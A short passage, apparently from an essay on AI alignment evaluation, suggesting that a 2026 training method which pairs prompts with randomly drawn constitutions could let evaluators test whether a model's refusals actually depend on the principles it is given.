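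*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) might allow a version of this test that takes less work. Its method pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so the model has to reason from whichever principles it receives. An evaluator could then change the principles and keep the request the same. If the model gave the same refusal under opposite principles, the refusal would not depend on them. A change in its answer would be harder to interpret, because a principle supplied in the prompt is itself a context cue.
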